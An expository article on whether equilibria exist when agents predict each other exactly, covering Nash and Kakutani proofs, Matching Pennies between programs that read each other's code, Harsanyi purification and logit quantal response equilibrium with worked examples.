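# Whether equilibria exist in games between agents that model each other exactly

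## Games, predictions and fixed points

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents do, such as people, firms or computer programs. Its central concept is equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Whether an equilibrium exists is especially important when the players can predict each other exactly. Each player then responds to a prediction of the others, and a correct prediction has to account for those responses, so the reasoning is circular. Some games have a consistent set of predictions without randomisation, others have one only if the players randomise, and some have none even then.

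### Two drivers and a bridge

A finite game has a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. This is essentially the definition in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). The higher the number, the more the player wants that outcome.

Two drivers, A and B, leave the same town at the same moment and choose between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge is fast for one car and slow for two, while the ring road takes the same time whatever the other driver does. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

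| | B takes the bridge | B takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the bridge** | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| **A takes the ring road** | 2, 5 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs are a rescaled version of a congestion example from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. When there are only two actions, one number describes a mixed strategy. Driver A takes the bridge with probability a, and driver B takes it with probability b. A player's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The bridge gives driver A an expected payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b, and the ring road gives 2 regardless of b.

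A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others do. Driver A's only best response is the bridge if b is below 3/4 and the ring road if b is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 both roads are worth 2, so each road is a best response, as is every mixture of the two. In general, a best response gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves optimal. Nash derives this from the fact that expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities.

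In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. The two-road game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver takes the bridge and the other takes the ring road. In the third, each driver takes the bridge with probability 3/4. Each driver is then indifferent between the roads, so driver A's own payoffs don't favour 3/4 over any other probability. Driver A's probability has to be 3/4 because only that value makes driver B indifferent, and the same holds with the drivers exchanged.

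### Mutual prediction as an equation

Suppose driver A has a response rule f, a function that turns whatever A knows about B's strategy into a strategy for A, and driver B has a response rule g of the same sort. If both predictions are correct, the strategies must satisfy two equations at once:

a = f(b) and b = g(a).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = f(g(a)). A value that a function returns unchanged is called a fixed point, so finding consistent predictions means finding fixed points. If both rules are best responses, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but the equations make sense for any rules, including foolish or vindictive ones.

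Without randomisation, each driver's best response to "bridge" is "ring road", and the best response to "ring road" is "bridge". Applying f after g therefore swaps the action twice and returns the original one, so both actions are fixed points. This gives two consistent predictions, so exact prediction alone does not determine which driver gets the bridge.

Suppose the two drivers are copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs. They must choose the same road, so the two equations reduce to a = f(a), which no action satisfies. If the prediction is "bridge", both copies take the ring road, and vice versa. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, but both put the drivers on different roads, so these players can reach neither. They can reach the mixed equilibrium a = b = 3/4, because both drivers use the same probabilities. Nash proved more generally that every finite game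 has an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries.

### Three kinds of exact knowledge

Predicting the other player perfectly can mean knowing the action they take, knowing their action probabilities but not how the random draw will come out, or knowing their whole response rule, which for a program means its source code. Whether a fixed point exists often depends on which of these holds.

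The difference affects the payoffs. If driver B takes the bridge with probability 3/4 and driver A knows only this probability, every strategy gives A an expected payoff of 2. If A knows which road B has drawn, A can always take the other one, and the expected payoff rises to 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 5 = 2.75. If B instead observes A's choice and then gives a best response, and A knows this rule, A takes the bridge, B responds with the ring road, and A gets 5. A gains here by influencing B's action, which a player who only predicts that action and treats it as fixed would not try to do.

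*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, an exploratory essay from an online forum, arranges these possibilities in a hierarchy, from acting, to reacting to the other player's plan, to choosing based on the other player's decision procedure. In its account of the ordinary equilibrium argument, the players can see each other's plans but not the random bits, so they know only each other's probabilities. The essay also objects to using best responses here. Computing a best response means holding the opponent's strategy fixed while varying one's own, which is strange when the opponent can see the variation and react to it. The objection is strongest when players know each other's response rules. It is weaker when each knows only the other's equilibrium probabilities, because the opponent can't react to a deviation they can't observe.

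Knowing a player's response rule does not automatically mean knowing its action. To work out the action from the source code, another player has to run the code or reason about it in some other way, and the code may itself need to predict the player running it. Two programs can still each have the other's source code, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points to a standard technique in computability theory for writing such programs.

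### When a fixed point must exist

If players predict each other's actions, we look for a fixed point in a finite set of isolated points, and the two copies of one program show that there may be none. If they instead predict the probabilities of those actions, we look in a continuous space, where two theorems of topology apply.

Brouwer's theorem applies to ordinary functions. If S is a non-empty, compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space, then every continuous function from S to itself has a fixed point. Compact here means that S is bounded and contains its boundary, and convex means that S contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

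In one dimension, a drawing is nearly a proof that a continuous response function f has a fixed point. The drawing is a square with the prediction x, from 0 to 1, along the bottom and the response f(x) up the side. Fixed points are where the graph of f meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, because response and prediction are equal there. The graph starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, since no response is less than 0, and ends on the right edge at or below it, since no response exceeds 1. Because the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

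Each condition matters. The function x + 1 has no fixed point on the real line, which is unbounded. Halving has no fixed point on the interval between 0 and 1 if the endpoints are excluded, because the only candidate, 0, is missing. A quarter turn of a circle has no fixed point either. The circle is compact but not convex, because it doesn't include the points inside it. The pair {bridge, ring road} is also not convex, because it has nothing between its two members. The main mathematical benefit of mixed strategies is that they add the points in between, so the set of all mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game is convex as well as compact.

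Exact best responses, however, are not continuous. In the square, driver A's best response runs along the top edge, at 1, for every prediction below 3/4, and along the bottom edge, at 0, for every prediction above it. At 3/4 the graph jumps from top to bottom across the diagonal. If the driver breaks the tie at 3/4 by always taking the bridge, or by always taking the ring road, the graph never touches the diagonal and a = f(a) has no solution.

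Kakutani's theorem deals with such jumps by allowing a prediction to have a set of responses. Let S be compact and convex as before, and let φ assign to every point x of S a non-empty, convex set φ(x) of responses in S. Suppose also that φ has a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of predictions converges to x, and responses to those predictions converge to y, then y is in φ(x). Then some point x of S belongs to φ(x).

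Best responses meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. At least one always exists, any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and the graph is closed because expected payoffs vary continuously with the prediction. In the two-road game, every number from 0 to 1 is a best response to 3/4, so the graph has a vertical segment where the jump was, and this segment meets the diagonal at 3/4. If the driver had to pick one road at 3/4 instead of mixing, the response set would be {0, 1}, which is not convex, and there would be no fixed point. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, applied Kakutani's theorem to the best-response map to show that every finite game has an equilibrium.

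The theorem shows that 3/4 is among the best responses to 3/4, but gives neither driver a reason to choose it over the others. That is enough to prove an equilibrium exists, but a program that predicts its opponent and then outputs a best response also needs a definite rule for breaking ties, and most such rules miss the equilibrium. Neither theorem gives a method for finding the fixed point. If both drivers start with a prediction of 1/2 and keep responding exactly, the next prediction is 1, then 0, then 1 again, and so on forever.

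### Smoothed responses

Another way to deal with the jump is to change the response rule. A smoothed best response is a continuous rule that gives better actions higher probability and every action some probability. The commonest is the logit response, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). Written out for action i, with u standing for expected payoff and the sum running over all the player's actions, the rule is

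Pr(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ).

With two actions, the logit response rule gives the first action probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λx)), where x is the expected payoff of the first action minus that of the second, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches an exact best response wherever one action is strictly better.

Suppose driver A predicts that B will take the bridge with probability 1/2. The bridge is worth 5 − 4 × 1/2 = 3 to A and the ring road 2, so x = 1. If A plays an exact best response, A takes the bridge for certain. If A plays the logit response with λ = 1, A takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. This probability is about 0.55 with λ = 0.2 and 0.88 with λ = 2.

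Goeree and colleagues compare the logit rule with an older, simpler rule in which an action's probability is its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs. The simpler rule doesn't work if payoffs can be negative, and its probabilities shift with changes that have no strategic meaning. For payoffs of 3 and 2, it gives the better action a probability of 0.60, but adding 10 to both payoffs lowers this to 0.52. The logit rule, with λ = 1, gives 0.73 in both cases, because its exponentials make the probability depend only on the difference between payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ can be interpreted only if the scale of the payoffs is known.

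In the square, the logit response with λ = 1 is a smooth curve that falls from about 0.95 at the left edge to about 0.27 at the right. Brouwer's theorem applies, and the curve crosses the diagonal at about 0.62. If two drivers each predict 0.62 and respond by this rule, each will take the bridge with probability 0.62. The rule itself produces that probability, with no tie to break. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the name quantal response equilibrium for such a fixed point. This one differs from the Nash equilibrium at 3/4. At a prediction of 0.62, the bridge is worth about 2.5 and the ring road 2, so each driver mistakenly takes the ring road more than a third of the time, and each driver's prediction correctly allows for the other's mistakes.

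Three questions apply to any case of mutual prediction. Does a fixed point exist? Which assumption about the available strategies, the response rules or the players' knowledge of each other guarantees it or rules it out? What changes when smoothed responses replace exact best responses? Smoothing removes jumps, so it restores the fixed point when a jump is the only obstacle, although players then make some mistakes. It does not make an unbounded set of strategies compact, and it does not settle whether a player who can read another's response rule should react to that rule or exploit it.

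## Matching Pennies between two programs that read each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a penny. One player, Even, wins if the pennies match, and the other, Odd, wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Even's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Odd plays Heads | Odd plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even plays Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Even plays Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

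Fallenstein and colleagues use this game to show that two programs can't always predict each other's actions. Even and Odd are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each predicted the other's action correctly and gave a best response, Even would play the same action as Odd and Odd would play the opposite of Even's, which is impossible.

If Even plays Heads, Odd predicts this and plays Tails. Even predicts Tails and therefore plays Tails, contradicting the assumption. If Even plays Tails, Odd plays Heads, so Even predicts Heads and plays Heads, which is also a contradiction. A deterministic program must play one or the other, so at least one of the predictions must be wrong. The two-road game avoids this problem because each driver does the opposite of what they predict the other will do, and the two reversals cancel. In Matching Pennies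 only Odd does the opposite, so tracing the predictions from Even to Odd and back always changes Even's action.

### Simulation and its limits

The obvious way for Even to predict Odd is to run Odd's code. But if Odd's code starts by running Even's, the two programs keep calling each other and neither ever outputs an action. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, because the recursion never ends.

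A time limit stops the regress, but one program then predicts the other wrongly. If Even stops simulating after a million steps and plays Heads, an Odd with a longer limit can simulate Even's whole run and play Tails. One program can therefore predict the other, as long as the other does not also predict it.

Analysing Odd's code without running it doesn't work for Even either, at least as a general method. For any program Even, someone can write an Odd that contains its own source code, works out what Even outputs when given that code, and outputs the opposite. If Even outputs anything against this Odd, Even loses. If Even never outputs anything, neither does Odd, and the rules have to assign each a default action. Whatever the defaults are, one of the players would have done better by choosing the other side of the penny.

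Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, applied this kind of argument to players that are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that exchange their complete designs, coded as numbers, before the game. A perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict its opponents from their designs. A universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description, can do this as an observer, but it can't predict its opponents perfectly while also playing against them. Binmore concluded that, in this sense, "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal". This conclusion depends on requiring rational players to predict actions. A player who only has to respond well to correct probabilities has a much easier task.

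More powerful computers would not solve the problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. If Even alone had one, it could check whether Odd stops and, if so, safely run Odd to the end. But if both players have the oracle, neither is an ordinary program, and the oracle's answers do not cover programs that consult it. A stronger oracle that did cover them would fail in the same way once both players had it. No device can give fixed, correct answers about every program that uses it, because a program could ask the device what the program itself will output and then do the opposite. The reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising some of their answers.

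### Holmes, Moriarty and the coin

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. In his example, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Moriarty on a train to Dover that stops once on the way, at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and get off there too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and this reasoning can continue forever. Morgenstern used the example again in 1935 to argue that perfect foresight is self-contradictory, as Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) recounts.

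After the 1935 article, the mathematician Eduard Čech told Morgenstern about a paper that John von Neumann had published in 1928. In it, von Neumann proved what is now called the minimax theorem, which applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It states that if players may randomise, there is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. In Matching Pennies this payoff is 1/2, and either player can guarantee it by tossing a fair coin.

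Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the Holmes example in their 1944 book on game theory. Moriarty gets 100 if both men get off at the same station, −50 if Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty is in Canterbury, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty travels on to Dover. Holmes's payoffs are the negatives of these. In the only equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. Holmes's expected payoff is then −40 whatever Moriarty does.

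Holmes's choice of these probabilities matters. If both men toss fair coins, Holmes's expected payoff is −37.5, according to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*. That is slightly better for him than the equilibrium, but if Moriarty knows about the coin, he will travel to Dover every time, and Holmes's expected payoff will fall to −50.

Randomising protects Holmes only if Moriarty doesn't know the outcome of the draw, though he can know the probability 0.4. If he knew the outcome, he would catch Holmes every time. Likewise, a program's random bits have to come from somewhere its opponent can't read. A program that generates its choices from a seed written in its own code is deterministic, so the argument against mutual prediction applies to it unchanged.

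Decision theorists have a related test for whether a choice is stable under prediction, which Fallenstein and colleagues take from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is ratifiable if it is still the best action once the player treats their choosing it as evidence. If the players predict each other accurately, Even's choice of Heads is evidence that Odd has predicted Heads and will play Tails, so Even would rather have chosen Tails. Heads therefore fails the test, and Tails fails for the same reason. Tossing a fair coin passes, because Odd can't win more than half the time even after predicting that Even will toss it.

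### A proof of Nash's theorem

Von Neumann's theorem covers two players with opposed interests, while Nash's covers any finite game and has a short proof using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Kjeldsen (2001) argues in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that in 1928 von Neumann was not yet aware of the connection with fixed points.

Let S be the set of all mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game. For each profile s in S, let φ(s) be the set of profiles in which every player plays a best response to the others' strategies in s. A profile s that belongs to φ(s) is a Nash equilibrium. The remaining step is to check that S and φ satisfy Kakutani's conditions. In Matching Pennies, a profile is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability that Even plays Heads and q is the probability that Odd does. Even's expected payoff is q from Heads and 1 − q from Tails. Odd's is 1 − p from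 Heads and p from Tails.

**S is non-empty, compact and convex.** Each player's probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such lists of probabilities is bounded and includes its boundary, and averaging two lists in the set gives another list in the set. S combines one of these sets for each player, so it has the same properties. In Matching Pennies, S is the unit square, including its edges.

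**φ(s) is never empty.** Each player has finitely many actions, so at least one has the highest expected payoff. A mixture's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of single actions, so no mixture can beat that action. In Matching Pennies, Heads is a best response for Even when q is at least 1/2, and Tails is a best response when q is at most 1/2.

**φ(s) is convex.** If two strategies both give a player the highest possible expected payoff, any mixture of them does too, so each player's set of best responses is convex. Even's set is {1} when q is above 1/2, {0} when q is below 1/2, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 when q equals 1/2. Odd's set is {0} when p is above 1/2, {1} when p is below 1/2, and the whole interval when p equals 1/2.

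**φ has a closed graph.** If a sequence of profiles converges to s, and a sequence of best responses to them converges to t, then t is in φ(s). Each player's response in the sequence earns at least as much as any of that player's actions would. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so they change continuously, and this inequality still holds in the limit. In Matching Pennies, as q approaches 1/2 from above, Even's best response is 1, which is still a best response at q = 1/2. As q approaches 1/2 from below, the best response is 0, which is also a best response at 1/2.

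Kakutani's theorem gives a profile s that belongs to φ(s), which completes the proof. In Matching Pennies, that profile is p = q = 1/2. If q were above 1/2, Even would play Heads for certain, so Odd would play Tails and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, Even would play Tails for certain, so Odd would play Heads and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. The same reasoning applies to p.

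Computing this equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra, but no program can compute a best reply to every opposing program. The economist Roger Koppl drew a similar contrast in the discussion under Organizations and Markets' *Computable Entrepreneurship* (2009), after Peter Klein pointed out that Nash defined equilibrium without making any claim about whether players can compute their strategies.

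### What an indifferent player does

Kakutani's theorem requires the whole interval of best responses at 1/2, but a program has to do something definite when it is indifferent. In *My take on higher-order game theory*, an online essay about agents that reason about each other's reasoning, Nisan Stiennon considers a case where Even always plays Heads when indifferent. Even then plays Heads if q is at least 1/2 and Tails otherwise, so p is always 1 or 0. If p is 1, Odd's only best response is Tails, so q is 0, and Even plays Tails. If p is 0, Odd's only best response is Heads, so q is 1, and Even plays Heads. No pair of strategies is consistent, even though Odd can mix in any proportion.

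The closed-graph condition fails because Even's response is 0 as q approaches 1/2 from below, but 1 at q = 1/2.

Tossing a fair coin when indifferent would work for Even, but not for Moriarty. If Moriarty tosses a coin, Holmes's best response is to go to Dover for certain, and Moriarty is then no longer indifferent. Moriarty has to go to Dover with probability 0.6 to make Holmes indifferent.

Stiennon answers that a realistic Even could never be sure it was indifferent. If Even can calculate q to any number of digits but never all of them, it can't confirm that q is exactly 1/2, so it keeps calculating more digits. Some tiny error in its belief then determines its choice. Stiennon suggests that this can produce the equilibrium mixture, but does not derive the proportions.

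Errors could produce even an uneven mixture. Suppose Moriarty's estimate of Holmes's probability of going to Dover contains an error, equally likely to take any value between −0.01 and 0.01, and Holmes's estimate of Moriarty's probability contains an independent error of the same kind. Moriarty goes to Dover if his estimate is above 0.4, and Holmes goes to Dover if his is below 0.6. These rules are consistent with each other when Moriarty goes to Dover with probability about 0.602 and Holmes with probability about 0.402. Holmes's probability is then just far enough above 0.4 for Moriarty's estimate to exceed the threshold about 60% of the time. As the errors shrink, the probabilities approach 0.6 and 0.4. Neither man tries to mix in the right proportions, since small shifts in the other's probability are enough to produce them.

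In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi gave an explanation, called purification, that doesn't require players to make mistakes. Suppose that before each game Even receives a private bonus or penalty x for playing Heads, drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1, and Odd receives a similar private payment. The advantage of Heads over Tails for Even is now 2q − 1 + x. If q is 1/2, Even strictly prefers Heads when x is positive and Tails when x is negative, so Even plays Heads half the time. The same is true of Odd. Each player almost always has a strict preference, but the other player, who can't see the payment, considers Heads and Tails equally likely. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, play with small enough private payments of this kind can approximate any mixed equilibrium as closely as one likes.

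Harsanyi's shocks have to stay private. If Odd can find x in Even's source code, Odd can work out Even's action, and the original contradiction returns. The players also have to start with correct probabilities for each other, which they may be unable to learn. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proved that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other's behaviour.

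Replacing best responses with logit responses removes the tie-breaking problem too. The two response rules become

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(2p − 1))).

At p = q = 1/2 both exponents are zero, so both rules return 1/2. This is a fixed point for every finite precision λ. It is the only one, because Even's response never falls as q rises and Odd's never rises as p rises. At λ = 100, Even plays Heads with probability 0.88 when q is 0.51, but Even's response curve still passes through 1/2 without a jump. The smoothed equilibrium is exactly the Nash equilibrium, unlike in the two-road game.

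### Players of equal computing power

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, claim that two agents may fail to reach an equilibrium because they have the same computing power. In their model, each player commits at the start to an infinite sequence of actions and receives the long-run average payoff. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat its output from there, so every sequence ends in a repeating block. A player's computing power is the length of this block, and at first Li and Deng require each player to use a block of their full length. Agents reach an equilibrium in this model if their regret, the most that either could gain by switching sequences, can be brought towards zero as the blocks grow.

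Suppose Even repeats the block Heads, Tails, and Odd repeats the block Heads, Tails, Tails. The lengths 2 and 3 have no common factor, so over six rounds each position in Even's block is paired with each position in Odd's exactly once. Even therefore wins as often as it would on average against an opponent who plays Heads at random with probability 1/3. Even wins half the rounds but could win two thirds by always playing Tails, so its regret is 1/6. Longer blocks can bring the regret as close to zero as desired.

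With blocks of equal length, the positions always line up the same way. One player wins at most half the rounds and could have chosen a block that wins every round, so someone's regret is always at least 1/2. Li and Deng prove a general version for agents whose block lengths grow without limit while the relative difference between them vanishes. Such agents can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their lengths are always different after some point. Li and Deng interpret a failure to reach equilibrium as trade, because the players keep wanting to adjust.

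If players may also use blocks shorter than their maximum, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in this model at any level of power. The player with the longer block can switch to the opponent's length and win every round. If that player already wins at least two thirds of the rounds, the opponent can reverse every action in their own block and win at least two thirds. Either way, one player's regret is at least 1/3. Li and Deng attribute this to uncertainty about how much power the opponent is using, but in their proof the deviating player gains from knowing the draw, because they choose each action against a known sequence.

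The result no longer holds if the players can randomise independently. For any maximum length there are finitely many blocks, and the actions before the repetition starts don't affect the long-run average. The players are therefore in effect choosing from finite sets, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which they randomise over blocks. In Matching Pennies, each player can fill a block of the required length by tossing a fair coin for every position. The other player then wins half the rounds on average with any sequence, so neither can gain by changing strategy, whether or not the lengths are equal.

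Li and Deng acknowledge that their results would have to change if agents had true randomness, but argue that AI agents normally use pseudo-random numbers from a fixed seed, which makes the agents deterministic. This argument holds if the opponent knows the seed or can choose a sequence as if it did. If the seed comes from a source the opponent can't observe, the opponent faces a probability distribution over sequences, and two agents of equal power can be in equilibrium.

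## Noisy choice with exact beliefs: quantal response equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium requires players to know each other's probabilities and to respond to them without error. McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (QRE) keeps the exact knowledge but allows errors. It is a fixed point of smoothed best responses. In statistics, "quantal" describes a choice among separate alternatives.

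### Two derivations of the logit rule

The logit response gives action i a probability proportional to exp(λuᵢ), where uᵢ is the action's expected payoff. Two different accounts of imperfect choice lead to this formula.

One account adds a random shock εᵢ to the expected payoff of each action and lets the player choose the action with the highest total, uᵢ + εᵢ. The shocks are independent, and each has the extreme value distribution, Pr(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−λz)), whose standard deviation is about 1.28/λ. Action i has the highest total if every other shock εⱼ is below εᵢ + uᵢ − uⱼ. If εᵢ = z, the probability of this is the product, over the other actions j, of exp(−exp(−λ(z + uᵢ − uⱼ))). Multiplying by the density of εᵢ at z, which is λ exp(−λz) exp(−exp(−λz)), and integrating over z gives the probability of choosing i. With the substitution t = exp(−λz), the integral becomes

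Pr(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−tA) dt = 1/A, where A = Σⱼ exp(λ(uⱼ − uᵢ)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/A by exp(λuᵢ) gives the logit rule.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) explain in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the shocks have more than one interpretation. They may be errors a player makes in calculating expected payoffs, or they may be real parts of the player's payoff that the model leaves out, in which case the player makes no mistakes. If each player privately knows their own shocks, a QRE is an exact equilibrium of the game with the shocks included. This is close to Harsanyi's purification, except that Harsanyi let the private shocks shrink to zero, while in a QRE they stay the same size.

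The other account has no shocks. The player chooses a mixed strategy p to maximise expected payoff plus a bonus for randomness,

Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ + H(p)/λ, where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is the entropy of the strategy. It is 0 for a pure strategy and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. At the best p, the total must have the same derivative with respect to every pᵢ, so uᵢ − (ln pᵢ + 1)/λ is the same for every action. Solving for pᵢ gives exp(λuᵢ) times a factor that doesn't depend on i, and since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the logit rule again. Entropy is strictly concave, so the total has exactly one maximum.

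In the opening example, the bridge was worth 3 to driver A and the ring road 2, and with λ = 1 driver A took the bridge with probability 0.73. This mixture has an expected payoff of 2.73 and an entropy of 0.58, for a total of 3.31. Taking the bridge for certain gives a total of only 3. A logit player therefore exactly maximises a slightly different payoff, which adds entropy to the expected payoff with weight 1/λ. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) points out that using entropy as the bonus is itself somewhat arbitrary. The extreme value distribution is a similarly arbitrary choice, and normally distributed shocks would give a slightly different curve.

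### Existence

The existence proof is shorter than the one for Nash equilibrium. Let S again be the set of all mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game, which is non-empty, compact and convex. The expected payoff of each action against a profile in S varies continuously with the profile. The logit rule then maps each player's payoffs continuously to a mixed strategy, so the two steps together form a continuous function from S to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this function has a fixed point, which is a QRE.

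The proof doesn't use the exponential formula, so it covers any continuous response rule. Rules derived from payoff shocks are continuous whenever the shocks have a probability density, because a small change in payoffs then changes the best action for only a small share of shocks. If the shocks are always zero, the player chooses exact best responses and the jump returns.

### A larger prize for matching on Heads

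In the symmetric Matching Pennies game, the logit equilibrium was the same as the Nash equilibrium, but the two differ if one prize is larger. In this version, Row gets 4 if both players show Heads, 1 if both show Tails and 0 otherwise. Column gets 1 if the pennies differ and 0 if they match.

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

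Let p be the probability that Row plays Heads and q the probability that Column does. Row's expected payoff is 4q from Heads and 1 − q from Tails, so the advantage of Heads for Row is 5q − 1. For Column it is 1 − 2p. In a Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent, so q = 0.2 and p = 0.5. Raising Row's prize from 1 to 4 therefore lowers q from 0.5 to 0.2 but leaves p unchanged, because p only has to make Column indifferent and Column's payoffs haven't changed.

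Many people find this prediction odd, since a larger prize for Heads ought to make Row play Heads more often. In a logit equilibrium it does. The two equations are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(5q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(2p − 1))).

With λ = 1, the only solution is p = 0.72 and q = 0.39. When Column plays Heads with probability 0.39, Heads is better than Tails for Row by about 0.95, and the logit response to that advantage is to play Heads with probability 0.72. When Row does so, Tails is better than Heads for Column by about 0.44, and the logit response is to play Heads with probability 0.39. The symmetric game also has only one solution.

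Row's own payoff affects Row's play because a logit player moves away from 50–50 only when one action has a higher expected payoff. Column is indifferent at the Nash equilibrium, so a logit Column would play Heads with probability 0.5, not the 0.2 that the equilibrium requires. Column's probability falls below 0.5 only if Row plays Heads more than half the time. If Row's prize rises from 4 to 9, the Nash probability of Heads stays at 0.5 for Row and falls to 0.1 for Column. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, the probabilities move to about 0.89 for Row and 0.31 for Column.

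| λ | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.20 |

As λ increases from zero, Row's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, then falls back toward 0.5. For large λ its excess over 0.5 is about 0.69/λ, which is the amount needed to keep Column's probability near 0.2. Bland and Turocy (2024) note in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that p = 5/7 and q = 2/7 are an exact solution to both equations when λ = (7/3) ln(5/2), or about 2.14.

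### Why the limits are Nash equilibria

In the table, logit equilibria appear to approach a Nash equilibrium as λ grows. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, in every finite game, if a sequence of logit equilibria converges as λ goes to infinity, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that, in the limit, a player's action k has a strictly higher expected payoff than their action j. Because expected payoffs are continuous, k's payoff also exceeds j's by at least some fixed d > 0 in all sufficiently late equilibria of the sequence. The logit rule makes the probability of j equal to the probability of k multiplied by exp(−λ(uₖ − uⱼ)), which is at most exp(−λd). This goes to zero as λ grows, so j has probability zero in the limit. Each player therefore plays only best responses in the limit, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

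Brouwer's theorem provides a logit equilibrium for each λ. Since S is compact, any sequence of these equilibria with λ → ∞ has a convergent subsequence, and its limit is a Nash equilibrium. This gives a second proof of Nash's theorem, one that does not use Kakutani's theorem.

The entropy form also bounds the players' mistakes. A logit player's payoff plus bonus is at least the payoff of the best pure strategy, and the bonus is at most ln(n)/λ, so the player's regret is at most ln(n)/λ. In the asymmetric game with λ = 1, the bound is 0.69 and Row's actual regret is 0.27. With λ = 100, neither player's regret exceeds 0.007.

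### The path from λ = 0

The logit rule can also be used to choose among several Nash equilibria. At λ = 0, the only equilibrium is for every player to give all actions equal probability. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games, a single smooth curve of logit equilibria leads from this point to one Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity. They call this curve the principal branch.

For a given λ, the number of logit equilibria in a generic game is odd. Equilibria off the principal branch lie on other curves. Bland and Turocy explain that each of these curves starts from one Nash equilibrium at infinite λ, turns back at some finite λ and returns to a different Nash equilibrium at infinite λ. The principal branch can also turn back temporarily, so a program that traces it has to follow the curve even where λ falls and can't simply raise λ in steps.

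The result is limited to generic games because it can fail when payoffs are exactly symmetric, as they are in the two-road game. At λ = 0, both drivers take the bridge with probability 0.5, and this shared probability rises slowly as λ increases. At a λ of about 1.07, the path splits into three branches. One keeps the drivers' probabilities equal and leads to the mixed equilibrium at 3/4. Each of the other two leads to an equilibrium in which only one driver takes the bridge. The path therefore doesn't select a single equilibrium unless one adds a preference for the symmetric branch.

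A small asymmetry removes the split. Suppose the ring road is worth 1.9 to driver A and still 2 to driver B. The advantage of the bridge is now 3.1 − 4b for A and 3 − 4a for B. Near λ = 0, A takes the bridge slightly more often than B, so a starts above b. It stays above b along the whole path, because if the two were ever equal, A's advantage would be larger and the logit rule would make a larger than b. This rules out the mixed equilibrium, where a is 0.75 and b is 0.775, and the equilibrium in which B gets the bridge. The path therefore has to end with A on the bridge and B on the ring road.

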